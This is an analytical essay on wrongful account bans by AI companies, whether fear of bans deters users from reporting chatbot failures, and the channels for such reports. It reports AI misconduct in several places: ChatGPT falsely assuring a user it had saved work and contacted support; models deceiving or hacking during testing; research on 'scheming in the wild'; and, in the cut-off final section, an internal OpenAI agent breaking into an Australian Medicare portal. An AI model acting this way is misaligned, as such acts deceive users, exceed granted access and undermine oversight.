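Anthropic's reversal rate of about 10% is not a reliable measure of how often it bans people by mistake. About 96% of banned users never appealed. Some of them were presumably spammers who opened another account, while others may have been innocent people who expected no answer or never found the form. A rejected appeal also doesn't prove that the ban was correct, since the company is judging its own decision. And some successful appeals may be second chances for people who did break a rule.

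Reversal rates on other services vary too much to all be measures of accuracy. Maynard found that the largest platforms reversed their original decision in 39.1% of the complaints they ruled on. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Maynard suggests that shops often take down a disputed product and restore it after a second look, which may explain SHEIN's high rate.

Outside review has not produced a reliable error rate either. Independent dispute bodies decided only 7,770 cases that users brought against these platforms, and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. One such body, the Appeals Centre, rules for the user by default if the platform does not hand over the disputed content. Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a "large number" of these default decisions, in which no one outside the company had seen the evidence.

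### How a small error rate produces many wrongful bans

Suppose a hypothetical service has 100 million accounts, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, are abusive. Its software flags 90% of the abusive accounts and 0.05% of the rest, and the company bans every flagged account.

The company then bans 90,000 abusers and 49,950 of the 99.9 million legitimate users. About 36% of its bans are wrong, even though the software is mistaken about only one legitimate user in 2,000.

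In general, let *p* be the share of accounts that are abusive, *d* the share of those that the software detects, and *f* the share of legitimate accounts that it wrongly flags. The share of bans that are wrong is then

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

When abuse is rare, *p* is tiny, so wrongful bans can make up a large share of all bans even if *f* is very low. Better detection barely helps, because a third of the bans would still be wrong even if the software caught every abuser. Halving *f* would do more, bringing the wrongful share down to about 22%. The company could do that by having people check the flags or by waiting for a second violation, but real abusers would keep their access for longer.

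Some legitimate users face a higher risk of being banned than others. Consider a hypothetical group of 100,000 users whose saved conversations contain AI failures that look like abuse, such as instructions for self-harm or sexual content they never requested. If the software wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate users in this group, that is 20 times the average rate. If 0.1% of the group are abusive, the company bans 90 of the 100 abusers and 999 legitimate users, so 92% of the bans are wrong.

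Abuse may well be more common among people with such conversations. If 5% of the group were abusive, the company would ban 4,500 abusers and 950 legitimate users, so only about 17% of the bans would be wrong. But a legitimate user in the group still has a 1 in 100 chance of losing their account, compared with 1 in 2,000 for legitimate users overall. Someone deciding whether to keep a disturbing transcript would care more about that risk than about the company's overall accuracy.

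The original example also shows that a reversal rate is a poor measure of how many bans are wrong. If 3.5% of all banned users appealed, guilty or not, and reviewers recognized only 30% of the wrongful bans that reached them, the company would receive about 4,900 appeals and reverse about 520 bans. That is 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans, close to Anthropic's ratios for the first half of 2026, even though 36% of the bans in the example are wrong. The same ratios would fit equally well if only 0.4% of bans were wrong and every wrongly banned user appealed and won.

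To narrow this down, a company could have independent reviewers examine a random sample of its bans, including those that nobody appealed.

### The mistaken suspensions of 2026

OpenAI has acknowledged wrongly suspending some users on June 5, 2026. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces the company's status log. OpenAI started investigating login problems at 13:26 UTC and announced about two hours later that an issue had caused accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". It marked the problem as resolved that afternoon, found more affected users in the evening, and closed the incident the next morning, after almost 17 hours. The log does not give a cause or the number of people affected.

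Not everyone banned that day got their account back. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella, who wrote of not having "thousands of followers to make noise," described receiving a ban email on June 5 and then an apparently automated rejection of an appeal. An OpenAI support agent confirmed a "known issue" and suggested appealing again. When rvarella replied that the system did not allow it, the agent checked the records, said the outcome was unchanged, and closed the thread.

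OpenAI may well have banned rvarella for a good reason that happened to arise on the same day. But the company would not discuss the reason, so rvarella could not rebut it, and readers of the thread cannot tell whether the ban was a mistake.

A second group of complaints followed later in June, many of them from people who used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for security work. *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* reports that its poster lost an account on June 21 for what they described as testing their own company's app. In the thread about Pro 20x accounts, two of the banned users claimed to have OpenAI's approval for cybersecurity work.

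An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the company was investigating the reported bans. One user later said that OpenAI had restored their account and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. By then, their paid subscription had become a free one. Others in the thread were still receiving rejections.

Some of them suspected a billing fault. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) records one at about that time, on June 25 and 26. But a canceled subscription is different from a ban for cyber abuse, and OpenAI has not publicly connected the fault to the bans.

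The man with the television, a well-known security researcher, got his account back on November 3, after his ban had caused a public argument. OpenAI did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy in its email to him, which he posted online. This doesn't prove that publicity helped him, but it makes rvarella's complaint about followers easy to understand.

Another wave of complaints came a few days later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) collected unverified reports from November 7, including some from subscribers who paid $200 a month. Most said they had received no email. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) describes one user who was told by OpenAI that the account was linked to another closed account. The user denied ever having a second account and appealed, but OpenAI rejected the appeal after about an hour.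 When that article appeared, OpenAI had not given a general explanation or said how many accounts it had closed. Some of the closures may have been correct, since OpenAI prohibits inappropriate account sharing.

None of these users is known to have been reporting an AI failure. Their experience matters to people who report such failures because it shows that OpenAI bans some legitimate users by mistake and that some of those users have trouble getting a clear answer.

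### What happens to the conversation

A ban can cut users off from the only copy of a conversation they have access to, while the company may keep its own. Anthropic handles this better than OpenAI. People with banned personal accounts can still log in to Claude's website and export their data without contacting anyone. However, Anthropic may restrict the export depending on which rule the user broke, and it doesn't specify which violations lead to a restriction. Users therefore can't be sure the file will include the flagged conversation, which they would need as evidence.

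OpenAI's normal export requires an open account. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the download link can take up to seven days to arrive and expires after 24 hours, and the user must be signed in to the account that requested the file. Someone who requests an export on Monday, reports a failure on Tuesday and loses the account on Wednesday could therefore receive a link on Friday that they can't use.

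Banned ChatGPT users can instead request their data through OpenAI's privacy portal, which is where the support agent sent rvarella. In *Export chats from deactivated account*, a user with exams coming up and no other copy of their law notes had contacted both the support and privacy teams without getting the data. In *Seeking Advice After ChatGPT Account Deactivation and Pending Privacy Request*, another user had asked OpenAI to preserve and export their data before it rejected their appeal, and was still waiting for a response. Two posts are too few to show how most such requests end.

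AI companies can keep records that users cannot see. Anthropic retains flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. It could therefore still hold a score that marks a conversation as a violation after deleting the conversation, and nobody could check whether the score was right. According to OpenAI's *How to delete your account*, OpenAI erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless it has already anonymized the chat or needs it for security or legal reasons. A frightened user who deletes an embarrassing chat may destroy their own evidence, although the company might still have a copy.

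A later report is much weaker without the transcript. The user can describe from memory what the chatbot told them, but an investigator can't see what led up to it or whether the user had asked for it. Screenshots help, though they may leave out earlier messages that explain the answer. Allan Brooks, by contrast, still had his whole exchange, so Steven Adler could study it.

A lawsuit gives the user stronger ways to preserve and obtain the conversation. In American courts, a company generally has to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and the user's lawyers can demand that evidence during the case. A banned user who may sue therefore has good reason to ask the company in writing, as early as possible, to keep the conversation. But a lawyer must first decide whether to take the case, often without seeing the transcript. Arbitration also usually gives less access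 to the other side's documents.

The EU's general data protection law also gives people in Europe the right to request a copy of their personal data, even if their account has been banned. The company normally has a month to respond and may extend that by two more in complex cases. The right has exceptions, including to protect other people's rights.

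## Whether the fear of a ban stops people reporting

Users usually gain little from reporting an AI failure, so even a slight fear of losing their account could stop them. A simple model gives an estimate of how little fear is enough.

### A model of the decision

Let *B* be what a report is worth to the person making it, including the satisfaction of helping others. Let *c* be the cost of their time and effort, *L* the loss they would suffer if the company closed their account, and *p* the chance, as they see it, that reporting will lead to that loss. They report if

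*B* > *c* + *pL*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a report is worth $5 to someone and takes $2 worth of effort, and that their account holds $1,000 worth of saved work and credit. Reporting gains them $3, so they stay silent if they think the chance of being banned for it is above 0.3%. For a casual user whose account is worth $20, the threshold is 15%. For someone whose business depends on an account worth $10,000, it is 0.03%. The people who use a chatbot most, and who probably see the most failures, are therefore the easiest to deter.

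The model uses the believed risk of a ban because people act on what they believe. A true risk of 1 in 100,000 would add one cent to the cost of a report, but someone who thought the risk was 1 in 100 would count it as $10 and not report. A user who trusts the company completely could make the opposite mistake and report even if the danger is real.

Users have little information about whether reporting a failure could get them banned. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, but not how many of their owners had recently reported a failure. The contracts don't help much, because users tend not to read them, as Davidson and colleagues noted. People probably form their beliefs from warnings, forum posts and news stories about other people's bans. One widely reported ban could therefore deter thousands of users. It also means that a company that stopped penalizing users who report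 failures would change little unless it told them.

Strictly, *p* is only the risk of a ban that reporting adds. If a classifier has already flagged a conversation, the user may lose their account whether or not they report the failure, so reporting may be less risky than it seems.

*B* also depends on whether the user expects anyone to act. If a fix would be worth $50 to them but they see only a 2% chance of getting one, *B* is $1. Reporting takes $2 of effort, so they stay silent even when there is no risk of a ban. Fear of a ban changes the decision only for people whose *B* lies between *c* and *c* + *pL*. A promise not to penalize anyone would get these people to report again, but it would not sway users who think reporting is pointless.

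### Evidence from researchers

The most direct evidence of deterrence dates from 2024 and comes from people who test AI models professionally. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions at four companies but withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check what those researchers had done or what reasons the companies gave.

The same paper describes how fear changed people's work. Many researchers waited to see what happened to the first person who tried a kind of test, then did only what that person had got away with. Some had reason to choose less sensitive subjects, such as text instead of more provocative images. Others might share a finding only with close contacts or delay publishing it, which could leave the public unaware of the most serious flaws.

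The paper also reports that much of the research used Meta's Llama models, which people can download and test on their own computers without risking a ban. This suggests that researchers avoided that risk when they could. But OpenAI's models were also popular despite the risk, and researchers also value downloadable models because they can examine the models' inner workings.

These observations came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, not from a survey. The authors called their sample "imperfect" because it included people who had chosen to do safety research and left out those who had been too worried to start. Leaving those people out would make the problem look smaller than it was. But the authors were also campaigning for a safe harbor and had experienced some of these problems themselves, which may have made them more likely to notice cases that supported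 their argument. They did not estimate how many projects or reports were lost.

In March 2024, a review of seven companies found evidence of an appeals process at only three. Anthropic was not one of the three, but it now accepts appeals.

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reached similar conclusions later that year in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation. They studied six developers through documents and interviews with researchers. They found that researchers could lose their accounts through the developers' enforcement, that few developers had an adequate appeals process, and that existing safe harbors might not stop legal risks from discouraging research. These findings support the claim that researchers had grounds for fear, but they do not measure how much research was given up. The two studies are not fully independent,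 because Harrington and Vermeulen chose their six developers partly on the basis of the earlier paper.

Companies can also discourage disclosure without closing an account. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that some AI researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings.

There is therefore credible testimony that fear of suspension changed what some researchers studied and published. This is hard to apply to ordinary users. Researchers often know that a test breaks the rules, while most ordinary users come across a failure by accident, which should make them less afraid. But ordinary users are also less likely to know anyone at the company who could correct a mistake, and Longpre and colleagues thought such contacts affected how companies treated researchers.

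### Bans for testing and bans for reporting

When someone loses an account around the time they report a failure, there are three possible explanations. The company may have banned them for testing its product, and would have done so even if they had told nobody. The ban may have followed the report by coincidence. Or the company may have closed the account because of the report.

The artist whom Longpre and colleagues described as repeatedly suspended from Midjourney is Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on films including *The Matrix Resurrections* and *The Hunger Games*. In December 2023 he found that a new version of Midjourney could produce images almost identical to film stills, including one from *Joker*, and he posted examples on X. According to Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped his history the same day.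 Southen said the company also removed him from its group on the chat service Discord, The Decoder reported.

Southen and Marcus then investigated together for about two weeks and described the results in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. They wanted to find out whether a user could infringe copyright by accident. They began with prompts that named films. When they left out the names, Midjourney still drew recognizable characters such as Darth Vader. They eventually found that the single word "screencap" was enough to produce images that looked like frames from well-known films.

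Midjourney banned Southen's second account after he reported more results from it, then banned two more that he created to finish the project. He received no refund for the first account or the last two. Just before Christmas, the company also appears to have added a rule against using the service to "try to violate" other people's intellectual property, with penalties including legal action and a permanent ban.

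Marcus called the first ban retaliation, and the timing supports him. But Southen had deliberately produced copies of protected images, and Midjourney's terms already mentioned infringement, as Marcus pointed out. Midjourney might have imposed the later bans because Southen returned after the first one. The paper by Longpre and colleagues is not independent confirmation, because Southen co-wrote it. Midjourney may well have banned him for embarrassing it, but the public evidence shows only that he was testing the product and that the bans followed his reports.

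Tim Boucher's case is closer to an ordinary user's because he found the failure by accident. Boucher, an independent AI researcher in Canada, was using Midjourney to illustrate a book when the prompt "dystopian resort" produced nude images he had not asked for. Repeated requests for pictures of a beach party then did the same. Thalen explained in *Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art* why Boucher didn't report this privately. Midjourney's only email address was for billing, and the company sent people with other problems to a Discord server of about 17 million users, where Boucher expected staff to ignore him or other users to attack him.

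He published his findings on the blogging site Medium in January 2024 and later took them to the news site The Debrief. Its article *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* reports that Midjourney banned him without giving a reason less than 24 hours after the site published its first story on February 1. He asked for a refund, his images and an explanation, but had received no answer when this second article appeared.

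The publicity probably led to the ban, since Boucher had kept his account after making the images and writing about them on Medium. Boucher wrote only that the news story was "presumably" the cause. Even if he is right, Midjourney may not have been punishing him for speaking. Its guidelines required users to delete such images at once, and the story may have alerted the company to a breach. The ban did not fix the flaw, which Thalen's colleagues at the Daily Dot reproduced with a new account.

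Midjourney had banned another artist, Justin Brown, in 2023. According to PetaPixel's *Artist Banned by Midjourney Over Fake ‘Photos’ of Cheating Politicians* (2023), Brown made fake photographs of politicians having affairs as a warning about disinformation, and lost his account months later, after posting them on Reddit. The images probably broke the rules, but the delay suggests that Midjourney acted only because he drew attention to them. The company's terms still let it ban anyone at any time and for any reason, without notice or a refund, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

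More recent cases are weaker evidence of bans for reporting. In *Help! Banned (API + everything)*, a doctoral student researching the security of language models says their test prompts triggered a flag for "Cyber Abuse", so the ban was for testing rather than reporting.

Google banned a developer named Mark Russo after he unpacked a collection of images in his Google Drive without knowing that it contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The ban may at first look like a punishment for reporting. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* says Russo was building an app to detect nudity and wanted to test it on the collection, NudeNet, a public set of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train such software.

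On July 31, 2025, Google cut Russo off from his 14-year-old email account and the services that ran his apps. It rejected two appeals. Russo reported the collection to child protection organizations, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed it contained abuse images. The website hosting it then took it down. Google restored Russo's account after 404 Media asked about the case, and said its review should have recognized his upload as "non-malicious".

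Google banned Russo before he made his report, so the report was not the reason for the ban. The ban seems to have alerted him to the images. But anyone who reads only the headline might conclude that Google punishes people who report abuse images, and the decision model suggests that this false belief could deter them from reporting.

Ashley St. Clair claims that X penalized her for reporting. It removed her paid features but did not close her account. Engadget's *The mother of one of Elon Musk's children is suing xAI* quotes her claim that the company also barred her from buying the premium subscription again. X did not confirm its reason, according to NDTV. Grok told a user that she had probably violated the terms, but a chatbot's guess is not evidence of X's reason. Even if X was retaliating, it may have been for her public criticism of Grok rather than for her reports.

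There is no public proof that an ordinary user has lost a chatbot account for reporting a failure. Boucher's case is the closest, but he was a researcher who went on to test the flaw, and the evidence linking his report to the loss of his account is the timing. Such bans would be hard to prove, but if they were common, some of the many people who complain online about losing their accounts would probably have described one. They are therefore more likely to be rare than common and hidden. Users may still fear them, and nobody seems to have published a survey or experiment that measures how many do.

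### Other reasons for staying silent

Many users may have nothing to report, or not realize that they do. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey, found that most users of generative AI recalled a good experience with it but no bad one. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) used public posts on X to find cases of AI systems that appeared to pursue hidden aims. The paper warned that less technical users may not see such behavior as noteworthy, and that professional developers may have to keep their transcripts confidential.

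Children are especially unlikely to report for themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 child-related incidents in three public databases. Every account came from someone other than the child, such as a journalist or a regulator, and none was in the child's own words. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, were probably undercounted because they rarely produce a single event to report.

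People who recognize a failure may not know where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. They found that many researchers who look for AI flaws did not know about existing ways to report them, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Ordinary users are unlikely to know more than these specialists.

Even the feedback buttons inside a product may not help users report harm. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) looked at the categories companies offer for feedback on an answer. The menus always covered ordinary quality problems, such as irrelevance or the wrong tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some products put the "Report" option apart from the other feedback options. A user who wants to report a dangerous answer may therefore find only "not accurate",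 or give up. In the model, this raises *c* but does not affect *p*.

Others expect no useful answer, as Boucher did when he considered Midjourney's Discord. This expectation often seems reasonable, given the support staff's replies to Allan Brooks and the blame or silence that a few people described to Eom and colleagues. It lowers *B*, and people who get no useful answer once may not try again.

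Shame and privacy are harder to separate from the fear of a ban. A transcript may contain someone's sexual fantasies, their medical history or an account of a breakdown. Only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared let people report anonymously. Four people suing xAI over sexualized images fought to keep their names out of the case, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, but there is no sign that they worried about losing an account. If a company began to accept anonymous reports and received more of them, it could not tell whether people had been held back by shame and privacy or by the fear of a ban, because anonymity reduces both concerns.

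Most of these explanations have better evidence behind them than the idea that fear of a ban deters ordinary users from reporting. Researchers have directly observed incomplete menus, poor knowledge of reporting routes and people who got no help. But they have not compared the explanations, and the same person may have several reasons to stay silent.

Fear of a ban could also greatly reduce the number of reports a company receives while explaining only a small share of the missing ones. Suppose 1,000 people experience a serious failure, and 900 don't report it because they don't recognize it, can't find where to report it or see no point. If 50 of the remaining 100 don't report it because they fear a ban, the company receives 50 reports. Fear then explains only about 5% of the missing reports, but without it the company would have received 100 reports instead of 50.

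### People who complain anyway

The fear of a ban clearly does not silence everyone, since many people complain about AI companies in public. OpenAI's forum has many threads about account bans, the incidents in *Scheming in the wild* came from X, and people came forward with the reports behind *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. Southen kept reporting even after Midjourney banned him.

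This evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the forum complaints come from people who have already lost their accounts and have little left to lose by complaining. Their posts don't show whether they would have reported a failure while they still had an account to protect. People can also post on X or Reddit under a name that the AI company cannot connect to their account, or write to researchers who cannot ban them.

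Some of them may have chosen these routes because they were afraid to write to the company. If so, fear changed where they complained but did not stop them from complaining. That is better than silence, but the company may never see the report, and the report may lack the details needed to find the conversation. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for one common case. They say many jailbreaks end up on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, partly because it is so hard to work out where else to send them.

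A steady number of complaints does not show how many users kept quiet because they feared a ban. Chatbot use has grown so quickly that complaints could rise even if a growing share of users were too afraid to make them. Measuring deterrence would require comparing people who fear a ban with similar people who do not.

### An experiment that could settle it

A large AI company could test whether the fear of a ban stops people reporting by changing what users see beside the report button. A random half would see a promise that the company will not penalize them for anything in a report, with any exceptions stated plainly. The other half would see a neutral sentence of about the same length, such as "Reports help us fix problems," because any new text might draw attention to the button. The company would also have to ensure that the staff and software that close accounts follow the promise.

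The main result should be the number of genuine failures reported, not the total number of reports, because a promise of protection might also attract frivolous or dishonest reports. Independent reviewers could judge which failures are genuine without knowing which message each user had seen.

The experiment would need many users because few people report anything. Suppose 2 in 1,000 users normally report a genuine failure in a given month, and the promise raises that to 2.2. By the usual statistical standards, the company would need about 820,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, but far more than a university could recruit.

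At the same time, the company could test whether users stay silent because they expect nobody to answer. It would promise one group protection from a ban, another a personal reply within a week, a third both, and a fourth neither. If the promise of a reply produced many more reports and the promise of protection produced few, the company would learn that users mostly stay silent because they don't expect an answer.

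If fear of a ban stops people reporting, the promise of protection should increase reports most among users with long histories or prepaid credit, who have the most to lose, and among those whose conversations include a borderline request. If reports rose just as much among people with new, empty accounts, the promise might have worked by making the company seem more welcoming.

The promise could also discourage reports, because someone who had never thought about losing their account might start to worry on reading that the company won't close it. To check for this, the company could ask a separate random sample of users how likely they think a ban would be after a report. If most of them put the chance near zero and the promise reduced the number of reports, the company would do better to leave the promise out.

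Researchers outside the companies could run a smaller version by showing volunteers an invented conversation in which someone asks about suicide methods during a crisis and receives a dangerous answer. They would tell a random half of the volunteers that the company had promised not to penalize the user, then ask everyone whether they would report the answer. The results would be less reliable than a company's own because people often misjudge what they would do in a real crisis, but the researchers would not need any company's permission.

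## Where user reports of AI failures go now

Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot can tell the company, a government agency, a public database or a journalist. The company can look up the conversation and fix the fault, but it can also close the user's account. The others can't do that, but they usually can't see the whole conversation, and most can't change the chatbot. Whichever route they choose, ordinary users have no guarantee that they will keep their accounts.

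### Telling the company

The quickest way to report an answer is to press a button beside it. Google requires Play Store apps that generate content with AI to let users flag offensive content without leaving the app. The rule makes such buttons common on Android phones, but it doesn't require developers to reply.

When a signed-in user presses the button, the company knows whose account the report came from. People can also write to a safety address, such as the one in Anthropic's usage policy, without an account. The company could still identify a user who writes from an email address it doesn't know, because a useful report includes the conversation and the company could search its own records for the same text. Anthropic's policy does not promise a reply.

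Some people don't report AI failures to the company because they can't find out how to contact it. In March 2025 a mother in Utah complained about ChatGPT to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. She said it was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, which printed her complaint and several others, shows that she went to the FTC without contacting OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number for the company, not because she feared a ban.

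Others think they have reported a problem when they haven't. In April 2025, a user in Pennsylvania spent three days writing with ChatGPT and asked it to save the work. According to the user's complaint, ChatGPT replied several times that it had saved everything, had passed the problem to human support and was contacting the support team every hour. None of this was true. About a month later, ChatGPT misled Allan Brooks in much the same way. Such false assurances can prevent real reports, because a user who believes help is coming has no reason to look for the actual reporting form.

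Bug bounties offer better terms but are open to fewer people. The company says what it wants tested, and anyone who stays within those limits has permission to test. But the limits often exclude the failures that ordinary users encounter. OpenAI's first program, launched in April 2023, excluded problems with the content of ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic started paying for jailbreaks in August 2024, with a top reward of $15,000, but at first only invited testers could take part. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would defeat its safeguards on biology, and required testers to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

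These bounty programs pay people to defeat safeguards, which the ordinary terms of service forbid. They also have to respond to their testers, if only about payment. But someone who comes across a dangerous answer at home hasn't enrolled in one, and a bounty for defeating safeguards doesn't cover failures that occur without an attack.

### Public databases of AI incidents

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database, which collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, anonymously if they prefer, and editors decide whether to add it. The database relies mainly on public material, such as news articles, so a submission normally needs a link. A user with a private transcript would first have to publish it or persuade a journalist to write about it.

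The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that compiles its entries automatically from news stories, so a failure that no journalist has covered won't normally appear there.

Researchers can use both collections to look for patterns across companies, which they couldn't do with any one company's private inbox. The collections can do little for the person who was harmed, because they can't make a company respond or restore an account. They also miss failures that the news doesn't cover. Their reliance on published reports may help explain why *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* found nothing in children's own words.

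### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC accepts complaints about any company and stores them in Consumer Sentinel, a database that law enforcement agencies share. *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, from the government technology news site FedScoop, reported that the database held about 200 complaints about major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. FedScoop obtained the complaints through a public records request.

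Gizmodo made a similar request and obtained 93 complaints about ChatGPT filed with the FTC in roughly the year before August 2025. OpenAI put its weekly users at about 700 million at the time, which works out to about one complaint for every 7.5 million users. Most of those users live outside the United States and have little reason to write to an American agency, but the rate was tiny even among Americans.

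Many of the complaints don't involve dangerous answers. In the file that FedScoop published as *Responsive Complaints* (2025), people describe subscriptions they can't cancel and limits they weren't told about. One person lost $8,571 to a fake hotel-review job on a website with "openai" in its address. An investigator looking for AI failures has to separate them from complaints like these.

Some of the failures are very serious. A parent wrote that they had talked to ChatGPT after their son's funeral, and that it "confessed" to having made a joke about sexually assaulting a child. The parent immediately deleted every conversation and the app, keeping only screenshots. This is understandable, but it makes the case hard to investigate.

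The FTC doesn't reply to each complaint. Its spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency uses complaints to target its investigations and to inform the public about fraud. She did not say whether it was using any of them to investigate a particular AI service. One person in the released file wrote a second time after receiving no confirmation number for the first complaint.

The FTC removed complainants' names before releasing the documents, and it does not routinely publish individual complaints. The deletions also prevented Gizmodo from checking whether the stories were true, and FedScoop couldn't verify them either. Nothing in the process stops a company from closing a complainant's account, although the company would first have to find out who had complained.

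One complaint does allege retaliation. A ChatGPT subscriber accidentally deleted their own account on July 28, 2025, and OpenAI refused to recover the data, saying it was technically impossible. The subscriber had earlier questioned ChatGPT about its use of personal data and took its answers as admissions that it lied to users and manipulated them. They believed OpenAI was withholding the data to keep this evidence from them.

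This is weak evidence of retaliation. The user, not OpenAI, closed the account, and the user says OpenAI gives individual subscribers no way to recover a closed account. A chatbot's statements about its maker's secret practices are also unreliable, because it can generate a confession whether or not it is true. The complaint does show that a routine refusal can look like retaliation to someone who has lost a transcript they thought was important.

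### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC has since begun seeking records of safety incidents directly from the companies. On October 14, 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI *civil investigative demands*, a kind of subpoena that an agency can issue before deciding whether to sue. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of an investigation it opened in the summer. On October 26, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs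 testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

No complainant could obtain these records alone. The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it might act against a company that publicly promised not to penalize people for reporting and then penalized them for it.

Consumer complaints don't seem to have prompted the investigation, however. Curi links it to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively during testing. The companies had disclosed many such incidents themselves. Her description of the demands doesn't mention how the companies treat users who report failures, though a request for documents on safeguards might produce some of that information.

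### California's public portal

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of *critical safety incidents* from the public as well as from AI developers. The portal is running and is one of the few government channels built for AI failures that ordinary people can use. The office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center describes submissions as confidential.

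Most failures that ordinary people encounter do not qualify as critical safety incidents, which the law limits to four kinds of event. The first is physical injury or death after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's *weights* (the numbers that make it work). The second is physical injury or death after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a *catastrophic risk*, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

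Brooks's three weeks of delusion would not meet any of these definitions. The death of the woman whose family says ChatGPT coached her to reduce her epilepsy medication probably wouldn't either, because bad advice in an ordinary conversation doesn't seem to qualify as losing control of a model under the law.

Even someone who witnessed a qualifying incident might struggle to fill in the form. The law requires the reporting mechanism to include the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. An outsider can give the date and description, but needs some knowledge of the law to explain why the incident qualifies, and only the company is likely to know whether the model was in internal use.

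The state does not have to publish any results until January 1, 2027, when the first annual report on the incidents the office has reviewed is due, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The annual report will contain only anonymized totals and summaries, so a person who reported an incident may not be able to tell whether it led to anything.

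### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the European Union's AI Act can complain to a *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces product rules. The complainant need not be a customer or have suffered harm. But the complaint must concern a breach of the Act, and a chatbot can give terrible advice without its maker breaking the Act. The Act largely leaves authorities to follow their own procedures for handling complaints, and it does not give complainants a right to keep their accounts.

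The Act also requires companies to report *serious incidents*, such as deaths, serious damage to health and violations of fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, are to report to national authorities, though the rules for some of these systems have yet to take effect. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. The developers' duty matters more for users of ChatGPT or Claude, because an ordinary chatbot conversation does not usually involve a high-risk system.

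A company with a legal duty to report serious incidents can report only those it knows about. If users don't tell it about an incident because they are afraid of losing their accounts, the company may never learn of it, and then the AI Office won't either.

### Why whistleblower laws don't cover customers

Whistleblower law protects some people who report AI dangers, but the protection depends on their jobs. SB 53's main protections cover only those employees of a developer who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The largest developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, and must update the person each month on what it is doing about them. A customer who reports a frightening transcript may get only an automatic acknowledgment.

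The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more workers, including contractors, but still not customers. The EU's AI Act relies on the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive, which protects people who learned of a breach through their work. A nurse who saw a hospital's AI system make dangerous errors could qualify, but a patient who noticed the same errors would not.

The laws focus on workers partly because workers tend to know things that people outside the company can't see. That reason is weaker for chatbots than for most products, because sometimes only the user has read a harmful conversation.

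Proposals to protect outsiders have focused on specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommended safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices.

### What company disclosures can miss

Some AI failures involve no user who could report them. In these cases, the public depends on the company to discover what its system did and tell the people affected.

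Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) was researching medical spending. It was an internal version without the usual safeguards. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

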